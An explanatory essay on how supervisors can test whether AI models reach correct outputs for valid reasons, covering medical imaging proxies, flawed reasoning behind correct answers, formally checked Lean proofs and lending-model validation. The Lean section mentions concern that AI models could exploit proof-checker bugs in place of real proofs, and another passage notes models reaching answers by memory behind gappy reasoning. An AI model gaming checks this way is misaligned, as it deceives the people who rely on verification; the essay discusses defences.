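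In March 2018 the Basel Committee proposed replacing the ratios with the Spearman and KS metrics. It also added the amber zone so that desks would not go straight from pass to fail. A critic in the podcast *Montoro on FRTB thresholds and non-modellable risks* reverse-engineered the committee's calibration and argued that the amber zone was too narrow. (FRTB, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, is the reform that introduced the test.) The new metrics reduce the problem but don't remove it, because a correlation still depends on the size of the errors relative to the desk's profits.

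The banks have a good case when the errors are small sums. But the regional-bank desk should fail, even though it would also look well hedged after selling the index. A hedged desk's remaining risk is the difference between its holdings and its hedge, and a model that treats the two as the same can't measure that difference. Setting a minimum error in euros for failing a desk would separate the two cases, because the first model is wrong by about €0.1 million a day and the second by €1 million.

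The test binds banks only where national or EU law adopts it, and adoption has been slow. US regulators proposed a version in July 2023, and large banks opposed it. In June 2025 the European Commission postponed the EU's new market-risk requirements to January 2027. In July 2025 the Bank of England proposed starting the internal-model part of its package in January 2028, a year after the rest.

### Marking the right spot

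Software that looks for tumours can correctly identify a patient with cancer for the wrong reason. It might call a mammogram cancerous because of a harmless shadow when the patient has a tumour elsewhere in the breast. A test that scores only the result for each patient counts this as a success. Localisation scoring gives credit only if the software marks the actual tumour.

To score a device by location, radiologists first outline every tumour in the test images. The testers also decide in advance how close a mark must be, such as by requiring its centre to fall inside the outline or the marked area to overlap the outline by a minimum amount. Suppose a device flags 85 of 100 patients who each have one tumour, but in 20 of them it marks only healthy tissue. Its sensitivity is 85% by patient and 65% by location. A doctor who examined those 20 patients further might still find the tumours,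 but the device would not have helped to locate them.

Asking a model to mark where a tumour is can expose one that recognises the scanner instead of the disease, because knowing which scanner took the image doesn't help it place the mark. Testers also have to count false marks, or a model could score well by marking everything. If the accepted area covers 5% of an image, one random mark hits it 5% of the time, but at least one of ten random marks hits it about 40% of the time. Testers often plot the share of tumours found against the average number of false marks per image, at every setting of the model's threshold for making a mark. This plot is called a free-response curve.

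A device can still mark the right spot for the wrong reason. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a model that detects drains may mark roughly the right place. It would miss the untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Localisation scoring also doesn't help when a product returns only a risk score or when a disease affects the whole organ.

### Correct diagnoses with faulty readings

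When a model writes an explanation, graders can score that as well as the answer. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, on 207 quiz questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers told the model to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer, each under its own heading. Nine physicians from different specialties answered the questions themselves, then graded each part of the model's response with the official explanation in front of them.

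GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, against 77.8% for the physicians without reference material, a difference that could be due to chance. But 35.5% of its correct answers, or about 60 of 169, had a flaw in at least one part of the explanation. Among all the correct answers, the image description was faulty in 27.2%, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, had the same cause.

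The grades depend on the grader. When further physicians graded the 34 internal medicine cases, their agreement with the first grader on the image descriptions was only moderate (0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Physicians who did better on the questions also tended to find more flaws (rank correlation 0.92), although with only nine people in nine specialties, some of this could reflect differences between the fields. If the pattern is general, supervisors will miss more flaws in subjects they know less well, which is where they most need the model.

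Misread images have remained a problem in newer studies. For *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026), two medical experts graded 202 reasoning steps from 50 cases. They found errors in 44 of the steps, and 34 of those errors were misreadings of the images. These figures are out of all graded steps, so they aren't comparable with the 35.5%, which is a share of correct answers. Manual audits in *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) found models supporting correct answers with features that did not exist in the image. *MedQA-MM* (2026) uses the term "reasoning inflation" for treating a high score on image-based questions as proof that a model reasoned from the image, when it may have relied on cues in the wording of the question or the options.

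A good explanation is weaker evidence that an answer is right than a bad explanation is that it's wrong. In *Illusion of competence*, Kukuljan, Dasdelen and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to identify blood cells and explain its decisions. A specialist classified each cell, then rated the model's explanation without being told whether the model was right. The specialist rated most explanations of correct answers as excellent, but only 30% of the explanations of wrong answers as poor or misleading.

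However, when the model was wrong, it often described the features of the cell type it had named instead of those of the cell in the picture. Such an explanation will be accurate whenever the answer is correct, regardless of what the model relied on, so grading it adds little to grading the answer.

### Grading each written step

Developers of language models distinguish outcome supervision, which scores only the final answer, from process supervision, which scores every step. In process supervision, a grader reads a solution line by line and either marks the first error or grades each line. The grader judges whether the steps are true and support the answer. Checking whether those steps also produced the answer requires different tests.

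In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared grading each step with grading only the final answer on school arithmetic problems. Both methods led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but getting the steps right required feedback on the steps or a learned scorer that imitated it. Their best system reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from a previous best of 14.0%. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used about 800,000 human grades of individual steps to train a scorer for competition mathematics. When it picked the best of many attempted solutions, it chose a correct one for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a scorer trained only on final answers.

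Recent estimates of how often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning vary widely. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* reports the highest rates, from 50% to 69%. The rate averaged 68% on questions that require combining facts from several articles, 55% on school arithmetic and 51% on science questions. A solution counted as flawed if its reasoning scored below 0.8 on the study's scale, so the figures depend partly on that cut-off.

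Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, got a much better result from a small model they had rewarded only for correct answers. The model solved logic puzzles by choosing which of four conclusions followed from a list of facts and rules, such as that Alice has fur and that furry vertebrates are mammals. It made four attempts at each of 500 new puzzles and got 1,768 of the 2,000 right. The researchers extracted every factual statement from those 1,768 solutions and checked each one with a theorem prover, a program that tests whether a statement follows from given facts. The prover confirmed 94.6% of the statements. In 89.4% of the solutions, the statements before the answer were enough to establish it. The true figure may be higher, because the check missed some valid arguments, such as ruling out the other options.

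The design of the puzzles probably explains much of this. The researchers made each wrong conclusion by building a proof of the same shape as the correct one, then removing or reversing one fact or rule, so the options look alike until someone works through them. When a task offers no shortcut to the correct answer, rewarding correct answers also rewards valid reasoning, but few real tasks are built this carefully.

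The two studies' results also differ less than they seem to, because the studies count different things. The puzzle model's correct solutions contained 50.5 statements on average. If 5.4% of statements are false and errors are independent, only about 6% of solutions will contain none. Errors probably cluster, so the real share is likely to be higher, but a long solution still has many more chances to include a false statement than a short one. Comparing models by the share of solutions with at least one flaw will therefore favour models that write less.

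Training a model on correct steps can also make it worse at other tasks. Wang and colleagues trained a second copy directly on verified proofs for one kind of puzzle. Its statements were true 98.2% of the time, and its solutions were much shorter, averaging 6.6 statements. But its average score on eight other tests of mathematics and reasoning fell from 49% to 24%, while the score of the copy rewarded only for answers rose to 56%.

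A flawed step doesn't always mean the answer was reached for bad reasons. *GRACE* (2026) grades whether each step sticks to a text the model has been given. Among solutions with at least one step that strayed from the text, 49.5% still reached the right answer. In some of these, the model had filled a gap from memory and happened to agree with the text. In others, it made a mistake and then corrected it. A supervisor should worry about the gaps filled from memory, because memory and the text will sometimes disagree. Correcting a mistake is ordinary careful work, and a grader who penalises it may teach models to hide their corrections.

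The most suspicious pattern is a solution that has a gap in its logic but still reaches the correct answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examined such solutions in competition mathematics. The researchers made models answer without any working and looked at their most probable responses. For problems where the written solution had contained a gap, the correct answer was among those responses 83% of the time. Luck is a poor explanation, since the answers in one of the two problem sets could be any whole number from 0 to 999. The models evidently got the answer some other way, perhaps from memory. A test that scored only final answers would have credited them with solving the problems.

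Expert graders are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the work. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* describes a system in which one language model grades another against reasoning that experts wrote for each question. The system caught one case where flawed reasoning had led to the correct answer, and another where a wrong answer followed partly correct reasoning. This is cheaper than hiring physicians to grade every response, but experts still have to write the reference reasoning, and the grading model can make mistakes.

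### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a computer can check every step. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the software mathematicians most often use for this. Someone writes the proof in Lean's language, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each inference. A proof with a gap fails even if the theorem is true. For example, Lean would reject a proof that 16/64 equals 1/4 if it relied on striking out the matching 6s.

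On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean rather than as an ordinary paper in English. That was probably more than people had ever written in the language, and too much for any referee to read.

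Nobody had to. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported the same day that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

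The certificate covers four points: the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, the code proves that exact statement, and the proof is valid. Only the first requires human judgement. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the project that produced it. Given the library's definition of the zeta function, the statement takes a few lines, so readers could concentrate on those lines and their definitions while computers checked the other 17 million lines.

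*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and that some people worried an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had seen no AI do this without being asked. The usual defence is to run several checkers written by different programmers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and the community used it on the Riemann proof.

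The statement is easier to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it. A true statement of the wrong theorem is more dangerous, since its proof will pass. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. For around 38 of those, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily have assumed so.

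Some statements are also very long. Stating the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, requires about 5,600 lines of definitions in the AI-written library that contains its proof. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. Checking every step of a proof is of limited use if nobody has confirmed what it proves.

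When the statement is right, a supervisor doesn't need to know how the AI found the proof. Claude could have guessed, remembered or followed a bad analogy, and the theorem would still be true because the proof justifies it. Supervisors can rely on proofs this way only for claims that someone can state exactly and derive from agreed axioms. No axioms imply that a particular patient has pneumonia or that a borrower will repay. A computer could check that a diagnosis follows from a list of findings, but it would have to take the findings as given, and misread images were the most common flaw in GPT-4V's correct answers.

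The asthma rule from the pneumonia project would pass this kind of check, since a computer could confirm every calculation that led from the hospital records to the rule. A formal proof that patients with asthma are safe at home would need a premise about what happens to them without intensive care, and someone would have to learn what happens from patients.

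## Testing on data where the proxy and the real cause separate

Cases where a proxy disagrees with the truth often already exist in another hospital's files or in a small part of the developer's own test set. Testers can find them through external validation, which uses data from other places or times, or through stratified testing, which divides the data at hand into groups and scores each group separately. Neither method requires access to the model's internals, so a device reviewer can ask a manufacturer for both.

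### Testing at another hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a real example of an X-ray model that recognises a hospital. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in an Indiana network. The researchers trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested it on patients who were not in the training data.

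| Test patients | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the two hospitals' combined data than on data from either one alone. In nearly three-quarters of the pairs that AUROC compares, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without it from the NIH. A model can rank all of those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUROC of 0.861.

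Researchers trained a second network to name the hospital each image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The pneumonia network might not have been using the same information, so they tested this by drawing 10,000 patients from each hospital and changing only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. The network relied more on the hospital when the hospital was a better predictor of pneumonia. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at both hospitals, the AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 at the original hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

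Whether a test reveals a problem can depend on the test site. A network trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there, 0.717 at the NIH and 0.756 in Indiana. The drop at the NIH was statistically significant, but the drop in Indiana wasn't, partly because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. A supervisor who saw only the Indiana result would have had little reason to object.

A model can score lower at a new site without having relied on a proxy, because the patients may be harder to diagnose or the labels may mean something different. Mount Sinai's labels, for example, counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tried to rule out such explanations. They copied a common way of building COVID-19 detectors early in the pandemic, taking X-rays of infected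 patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another. Their 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and their negative images came from the NIH, so any difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly.

The resulting models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain's Valencia region. Simpler models showed the same drop, so an overly complex design didn't cause it. The drop also remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on the image, which left proxies as the best explanation.

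The half of the performance that remained in external tests didn't necessarily come from signs of the disease either. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at the new hospitals too, and infected patients were positioned differently from the others in both datasets. A model could use any of these cues and still pass an external test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease, and that external validation alone may not be enough.

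### Testing on later loans

A bank can rarely test a lending model on another bank's customers, but it can test the model on later loans. In an out-of-time test, developers might build the model on loans from 2019 to 2021 and test it on loans from 2022. If the broker who sent every customer to five lenders had improved its screening in 2022, the test could expose the default model's reliance on recent credit applications.

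The same test would miss the default model's mistake about missed payments if loan officers kept asking applicants who had missed payments for guarantors. A later sample differs from an earlier one only where something has changed, and the bank's own practices may have stayed the same. The test is also slow. Because the model predicts default within two years, the bank can't finish checking the predictions for loans it made in December 2022 until December 2024.

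Medical models can also deteriorate over time. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 X-ray model had an AUROC of 0.76 on patients from the dataset used to build it, which ended in February 2021. It scored 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution, which ran until January 2022. The two periods overlap, so time may not fully explain the drop.

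### Splitting the results into groups

External validation is least likely to expose a proxy that exists everywhere. For example, a model that detects collapsed lungs by looking for chest drains may score well wherever anyone tests it. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found this problem using only the original dataset. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a model trained on the NIH's X-rays and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded whether a drain was visible in each case of collapsed lung in the test set.

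The model's AUROC for detecting collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. Because 80% of the collapsed lung cases had drains, the overall figure mostly reflected the model's performance on patients whom doctors had already treated, not on those whose lives were in danger.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare this approach, which they call error auditing, with two others. One is to list the important groups in advance and label them all. They did this for a hip fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994 and found that it detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. Labeling is thorough, but it covers only the groups somebody thought to list. Error auditing avoids that limit, though rare groups produce few errors to read. The hip test set included only 38 subtle fractures, and the model missed about four of them.

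The other approach is to let software group the cases by how the network represents them internally, then look for a group with many errors. This worked well for collapsed lungs. Drains were present in 84% of cases in the low-error group and 17% in the high-error group, so a person comparing the two might have spotted the difference. But on a set of bone X-rays, the groups hardly differed in the features that mattered. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to a general difficulty: training encourages a network to ignore details that don't help with its task, so grouping cases by its internal features may not separate them by those details.

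### Collecting the exceptions

When exceptions to a proxy are rare, a tester can build a test set with many more of them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) for language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that models labeled a sentence as implying any other sentence made from its words. This rule often works, but "the nurse was thanked by the pilot" doesn't imply "the nurse thanked the pilot".

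McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples in a standard training set that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it. The 261 were weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them had a word such as "not" in the first sentence only, and a model could handle those by learning a second rule about negation without giving up the original rule.

The researchers used templates to write HANS, a test of 30,000 new sentence pairs. In half of them, the rule or one of two narrower versions of it gives the wrong answer. Four models that had scored well on the ordinary test were nearly always right when the rule gave the correct answer. When it gave the wrong answer, they were usually right less than 10% of the time, although guessing would have scored 50%. The average over the whole test would be roughly 50%, which would look like guessing. Scoring the halves separately shows that the models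 were consistently applying a bad rule.

Newer models can still learn the word-overlap rule. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) tested two small language models trained on data in which word overlap pointed to the correct answer 99% of the time. One of them, Llama 3.2 1B, got 95.75% right where overlap still pointed to the answer and 81.05% on a balanced set where overlap did not predict the answer. If half of the balanced set followed the rule, the model got about 66% of the exceptions right. That is far better than the 2019 models did on HANS, though HANS may be a harder test.

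### Models that tie and then part

A supervisor who has tested one copy of a model may know little about the next copy. Suppose a model's score is

*f* = *w₁a* + *w₂b*

where *a* is the real cause, *b* is a proxy, and the two are equal in every training case. Any weights that add up to 1 then give exactly the same outputs, so neither training nor an ordinary test can distinguish a model that uses only the cause (*w₁* = 1) from one that uses only the proxy (*w₂* = 1). A case with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 separates them at once, because the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

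D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind. Which model it produces may depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. They trained models that differed only in such choices, for tasks in computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. In every application, the models performed equally well on the ordinary tests but differently on stress tests, which probe specific behaviour with selected groups, shifted data or altered inputs.

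Underspecification is a different problem from the one at Mount Sinai. There, recognising the hospital made the pneumonia network more accurate on the combined test set, so training any network to maximise accuracy on that data would favour learning to recognise the hospital. With underspecification, the proxy offers no advantage over the real cause, and some copies of a network will use it while others won't. A developer can therefore train ten copies and keep the one that does best in stress tests, but will then need fresh data to check that its result wasn't due to chance.

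Supervisors should approve a particular trained model, not the training procedure that produced it. If a manufacturer retrains its model on the same data with a new random seed, the new model may be just as accurate overall but rely on different features of the data.

### What the FDA asks manufacturers for

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) explains that a model can learn an irrelevant feature if all the diseased cases come from the same instrument, or if photographs of melanoma include a ruler. The model's predictions may still look accurate. The agency warns that the spurious correlations may be "particularly difficult to identify" if the validation data contain the same confounders.

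The FDA recommends that manufacturers:

- keep the test data away from the people developing the model
- generally take the test data from sites that did not supply development data
- use more than one site, with at least three geographically diverse US sites given as an example
- report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment, such as the brand of camera
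- explain any differences between the version they tested and the version they release.

Reporting results separately for each site is especially useful. Even without the test in Indiana, it would have shown that the pneumonia network scored 0.931 on the combined data but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the two hospitals. Reporting by camera brand could similarly expose a model that recognises the camera.

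Testing at three sites can still miss a proxy. If the proxy works at a share *q* of hospitals, the chance that *n* hospitals picked at random include at least one where it fails is 1 − *qⁿ*. For three hospitals, that chance is 66% if the proxy works at 70% of hospitals, and 27% if it works at 90%. If the proxy works everywhere, as chest drains might, adding sites won't expose it. Choosing sites that differ in equipment and treatment practices should improve the odds, but the manufacturer has to know which differences matter.

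Small subgroups are another weakness. The FDA expects a subgroup to be large enough for a statistically significant result only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. Otherwise it asks for "reasonable numbers". A device that detects 70% of cases in a subgroup has a 15% chance of detecting at least nine out of ten, so a good result from ten patients with the condition is weak evidence that the device works well for that subgroup.

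The guidance isn't final, and its recommendations aren't binding. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the guidance on the B-list, the agency's second tier of priorities. On 2 October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it had become a top priority for fiscal 2027.

It is unclear how many authorised devices have been tested at several sites. The newest count covers only registered prospective trials, which collect their data after the study begins. HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers could link only 2.5% of 1,357 AI devices to such a trial. A manufacturer can test a device on old images from ten hospitals without registering a trial, so the share tested at several sites could be much higher. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports from the same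 research that 62% of the device studies used small, homogeneous groups. This figure is more worrying because such groups are less likely to include the patients for whom a proxy fails.

### Ranking suspects before training

Some tools now search a dataset for likely proxies before anyone trains a model on it. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes one called G-AUDIT, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed. G-AUDIT takes the data *X* (such as images), the correct answers *Y*, and any recorded attributes *A* (such as the patient's age or the hospital). It measures two things about each attribute.

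*Utility* is how much the attribute reveals about the correct answer. G-AUDIT measures it as mutual information:

MI(*A*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how uncertain they are, and *H*(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty left once the attribute is known. In the pneumonia experiment, 5% of all patients had the disease, which gives an entropy of 0.286 bits. When the rates were 9.9% at one hospital and 0.1% at the other, knowing the hospital reduced this to 0.239 bits. The hospital's utility was therefore about 0.048 bits, or a sixth of the total uncertainty. When both rates were 5%, its utility was zero. (G-AUDIT also adjusts its scores for chance, so they aren't directly comparable with these.)

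*Detectability* is how well a model can predict the attribute from the data. A diagnostic model normally receives the image without the patient's record, so it can use an attribute as a shortcut only if the attribute can be detected in the image. G-AUDIT trains a separate model to predict the attribute from the image, then calculates the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. The result could be misleading if the disease changes the image, because the model might predict that a patient is old from signs of a cancer that is common in old people. G-AUDIT therefore trains separate predictors on the cases with the disease and the cases without it.

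Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to 25,331 images of skin lesions, where the task was to tell malignant from benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

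The three most suspicious attributes have nothing to do with the patient. An image's dimensions can indicate which camera or clinic produced it, and a model could still detect the original dimensions after the researchers resized every image to the same shape. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but didn't help predict cancer in this dataset, while age helped but was hard to detect.

To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images and made it as informative as the real attributes. They trained a model on these images, and its AUROC fell by about 0.2 when they tested it on images where the mark pointed to the wrong answer. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and the test reversed its meaning, whereas most real proxies only become less reliable.

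A high score on both measures is only a reason to suspect an attribute. Age, for example, is a real risk factor for many diseases, and a doctor might want a model to take it into account. Someone who understands the task still has to decide which attributes should count, as with the inputs to a lending model. But G-AUDIT can at least give that person seven attributes to check, in order of risk, before anyone has grown attached to a model with a good test score.

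### Proxies that nobody recorded

Drenkow and colleagues write that their procedure would automatically detect proxies such as chest drains, which other researchers had found by hand. It could detect drains only if the dataset recorded who had one. The NIH's X-rays came without that information, and the radiologist added it after becoming suspicious. Subgroup tests have the same limitation. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that clinically important failures don't always match the attributes available to developers, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* makes the same point about image properties that aren't in any clinical record.

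Software can measure some of those properties directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each look for one feature of an X-ray, such as its sharpness or contrast, and check whether that feature alone separates COVID-19 patients from others. The detectors found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a dataset that computer scientists put together, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents AutoQC, a free tool that checks large collections of X-rays for similar problems and flags images for people to review. With these tools, nobody needs to have already recorded the feature, but somebody still has to think of measuring it, and a dataset with no sharpness or contrast shortcut could have another one.

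Researchers can miss a proxy even when it is visible in their data. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from those taken on its wards with 100% accuracy. The department could serve as a proxy for pneumonia, which 41.1% of the ward patients had, against 32.8% of the emergency patients. The researchers later learned that the two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they went through the images by hand. Even a model that Mount Sinai had built for its own use and tested only on its own patients could have relied on the scanner.

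## Changing one input and checking whether the decision moves

An intervention test changes one thing in the input, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the output changes. Pfungst did this when he put blinders on Hans. A supervisor who suspects that an X-ray model recognises the scanner can do it by editing the image, without having to find a hospital where the scanner is misleading. If the output changes, the decision depended on whatever the tester altered, at least in that case.

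A tester can alter the suspected proxy, which should leave a sound decision alone, or remove the real cause, which should destroy the decision. The usual summary of either test is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision changes:

flip rate = (1/*n*) Σ *dᵢ*

Here *n* is the number of cases, and *dᵢ* is 1 if the model's decision differs between the original case *xᵢ* and its altered version *xᵢ′*, and 0 otherwise.

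Suppose three models all correctly diagnose pneumonia in the same 100 X-rays, each printed with the marker of a hospital that treats many pneumonia patients. A tester replaces the marker with another hospital's, then goes back to the original images and blanks out the lungs, then makes both changes together. These flip rates, the shares of diagnoses that change, are invented.

| Change | Model that reads the lungs | Model that reads the marker | Model that accepts either |
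|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the marker | 2% | 94% | 3% |
| Blank out the lungs | 96% | 4% | 5% |
| Both | 97% | 95% | 98% |

The third model diagnoses pneumonia if either the lungs or the marker indicates it, so changing only one of them has little effect. A supervisor who only swapped the marker on these images would approve the model, even though it would also diagnose pneumonia in healthy patients at that hospital. Adding the marker to X-rays of healthy patients would have revealed this error.

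A flip rate can mislead in other ways. A change that moves a model's score from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't flip a decision made at 0.5, so testers should record the scores too. Even if none of 100 decisions flips, the true rate could be as high as 3%. Some language models also give different answers to the same question on different runs, so testers have to repeat the unaltered questions to learn how many flips happen without any change to the input.

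### Altered loan applications

Banks call this kind of testing sensitivity analysis. The 2011 US guidance recommended checking that small changes in the inputs move the output by an expected amount. It also suggested varying several inputs at once to find unexpected interactions. Doing so could catch a model like the one that accepts either clue.

A simple version of this test exposes the fault in the default model that has the wrong sign for missed payments. If a validator takes an applicant with a predicted default risk of 5% and changes only the answer to "missed a payment in the past two years" from no to yes, the predicted risk falls to 3.9%. The validator could also see the fault in the model's coefficients, but the test doesn't require them, so it works equally well on a neural network or on a vendor's model that the bank can run but not inspect.

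Investigators of lending discrimination submit matched pairs of applications that differ in one attribute, such as the applicant's race or sex. When people make the decisions, the two applications can get different answers by chance, perhaps because different officers handled them, so investigators need many pairs. Suppose they submit 500 pairs and both applicants get the same decision in 440. In 42 of the other 60 pairs, the lender approves only the white applicant, and in 18 only the Black applicant. If race made no difference, those 60 pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

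If a model always gives the same output for the same input, one pair of applications that differ only in one attribute can prove that the attribute affects the decision. But lending models don't normally receive the applicant's race, so testers have to change something that carries information about race, such as a name, postcode or college.

Inputs are also related, so changing only one can create an applicant who couldn't exist, such as a 24-year-old with 20 years in the same job. The model's training data contains no one like this, so its prediction is weak evidence of how it treats real people.

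Other impossible applicants are harder to spot. Suppose the default model also took monthly income as an input but gave it almost no weight. An applicant earns €4,000 a month and pays €800 of it, or 20%, towards debts. If a tester halves the income but leaves the debt share at 20%, the predicted risk barely changes, and income seems not to matter. If the tester also corrects the debt share to 40%, the predicted risk rises from 5% to 8.9%.

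The corrected application describes a possible person, but two inputs have changed. Both tests are legitimate. Changing only the income measures how the model uses that figure, while changing both inputs measures what would happen to someone who earned half as much. A validator who wants to know whether poorer applicants face a higher predicted risk needs the second test.

### Covering the lungs or the lesion

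Some proxies in medical images are easy to add or remove, such as the ink surgeons use to mark skin. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that this ink raised a certified neural network's melanoma scores and cut its specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly cleared, from 84.1% to 45.8%.

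A tester can hide the medical evidence by covering the lungs or the lesion with a plain rectangle, then run the whole test set again. If the model relied on the covered area, its AUROC should fall to about 0.5, the level expected from guessing. If the AUROC stays well above 0.5, something in the rest of the image still predicts the diagnosis. On the combined X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, for example, a model could still do well by recognising the hospital.

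The cover has to be the same for every patient. A cover that follows a lesion's outline still shows the lesion's size and shape, and both are clues to cancer.

A large grey rectangle also makes the image unlike anything in the model's training data. If a diagnosis changes, the model may have relied on the lungs, or it may have reacted to the rectangle. Covering an equally large area elsewhere, such as the abdomen, helps separate these explanations. The result is easier to interpret if the model still tells sick patients from healthy ones with the lungs covered, because the strangeness of the images can't explain its success.

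### Pairs of generated skin images

Someone still has to suspect the ink or decide where to put the rectangle. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues designed an audit that could find proxies nobody had listed. They published the paper in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*.

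Researchers audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions, including two from smartphone apps. For each classifier, they trained image generators to redraw a photograph so that the classifier's score moved to a chosen level. The new image had to look realistic and stay close enough to the original that the generator could approximately restore it.

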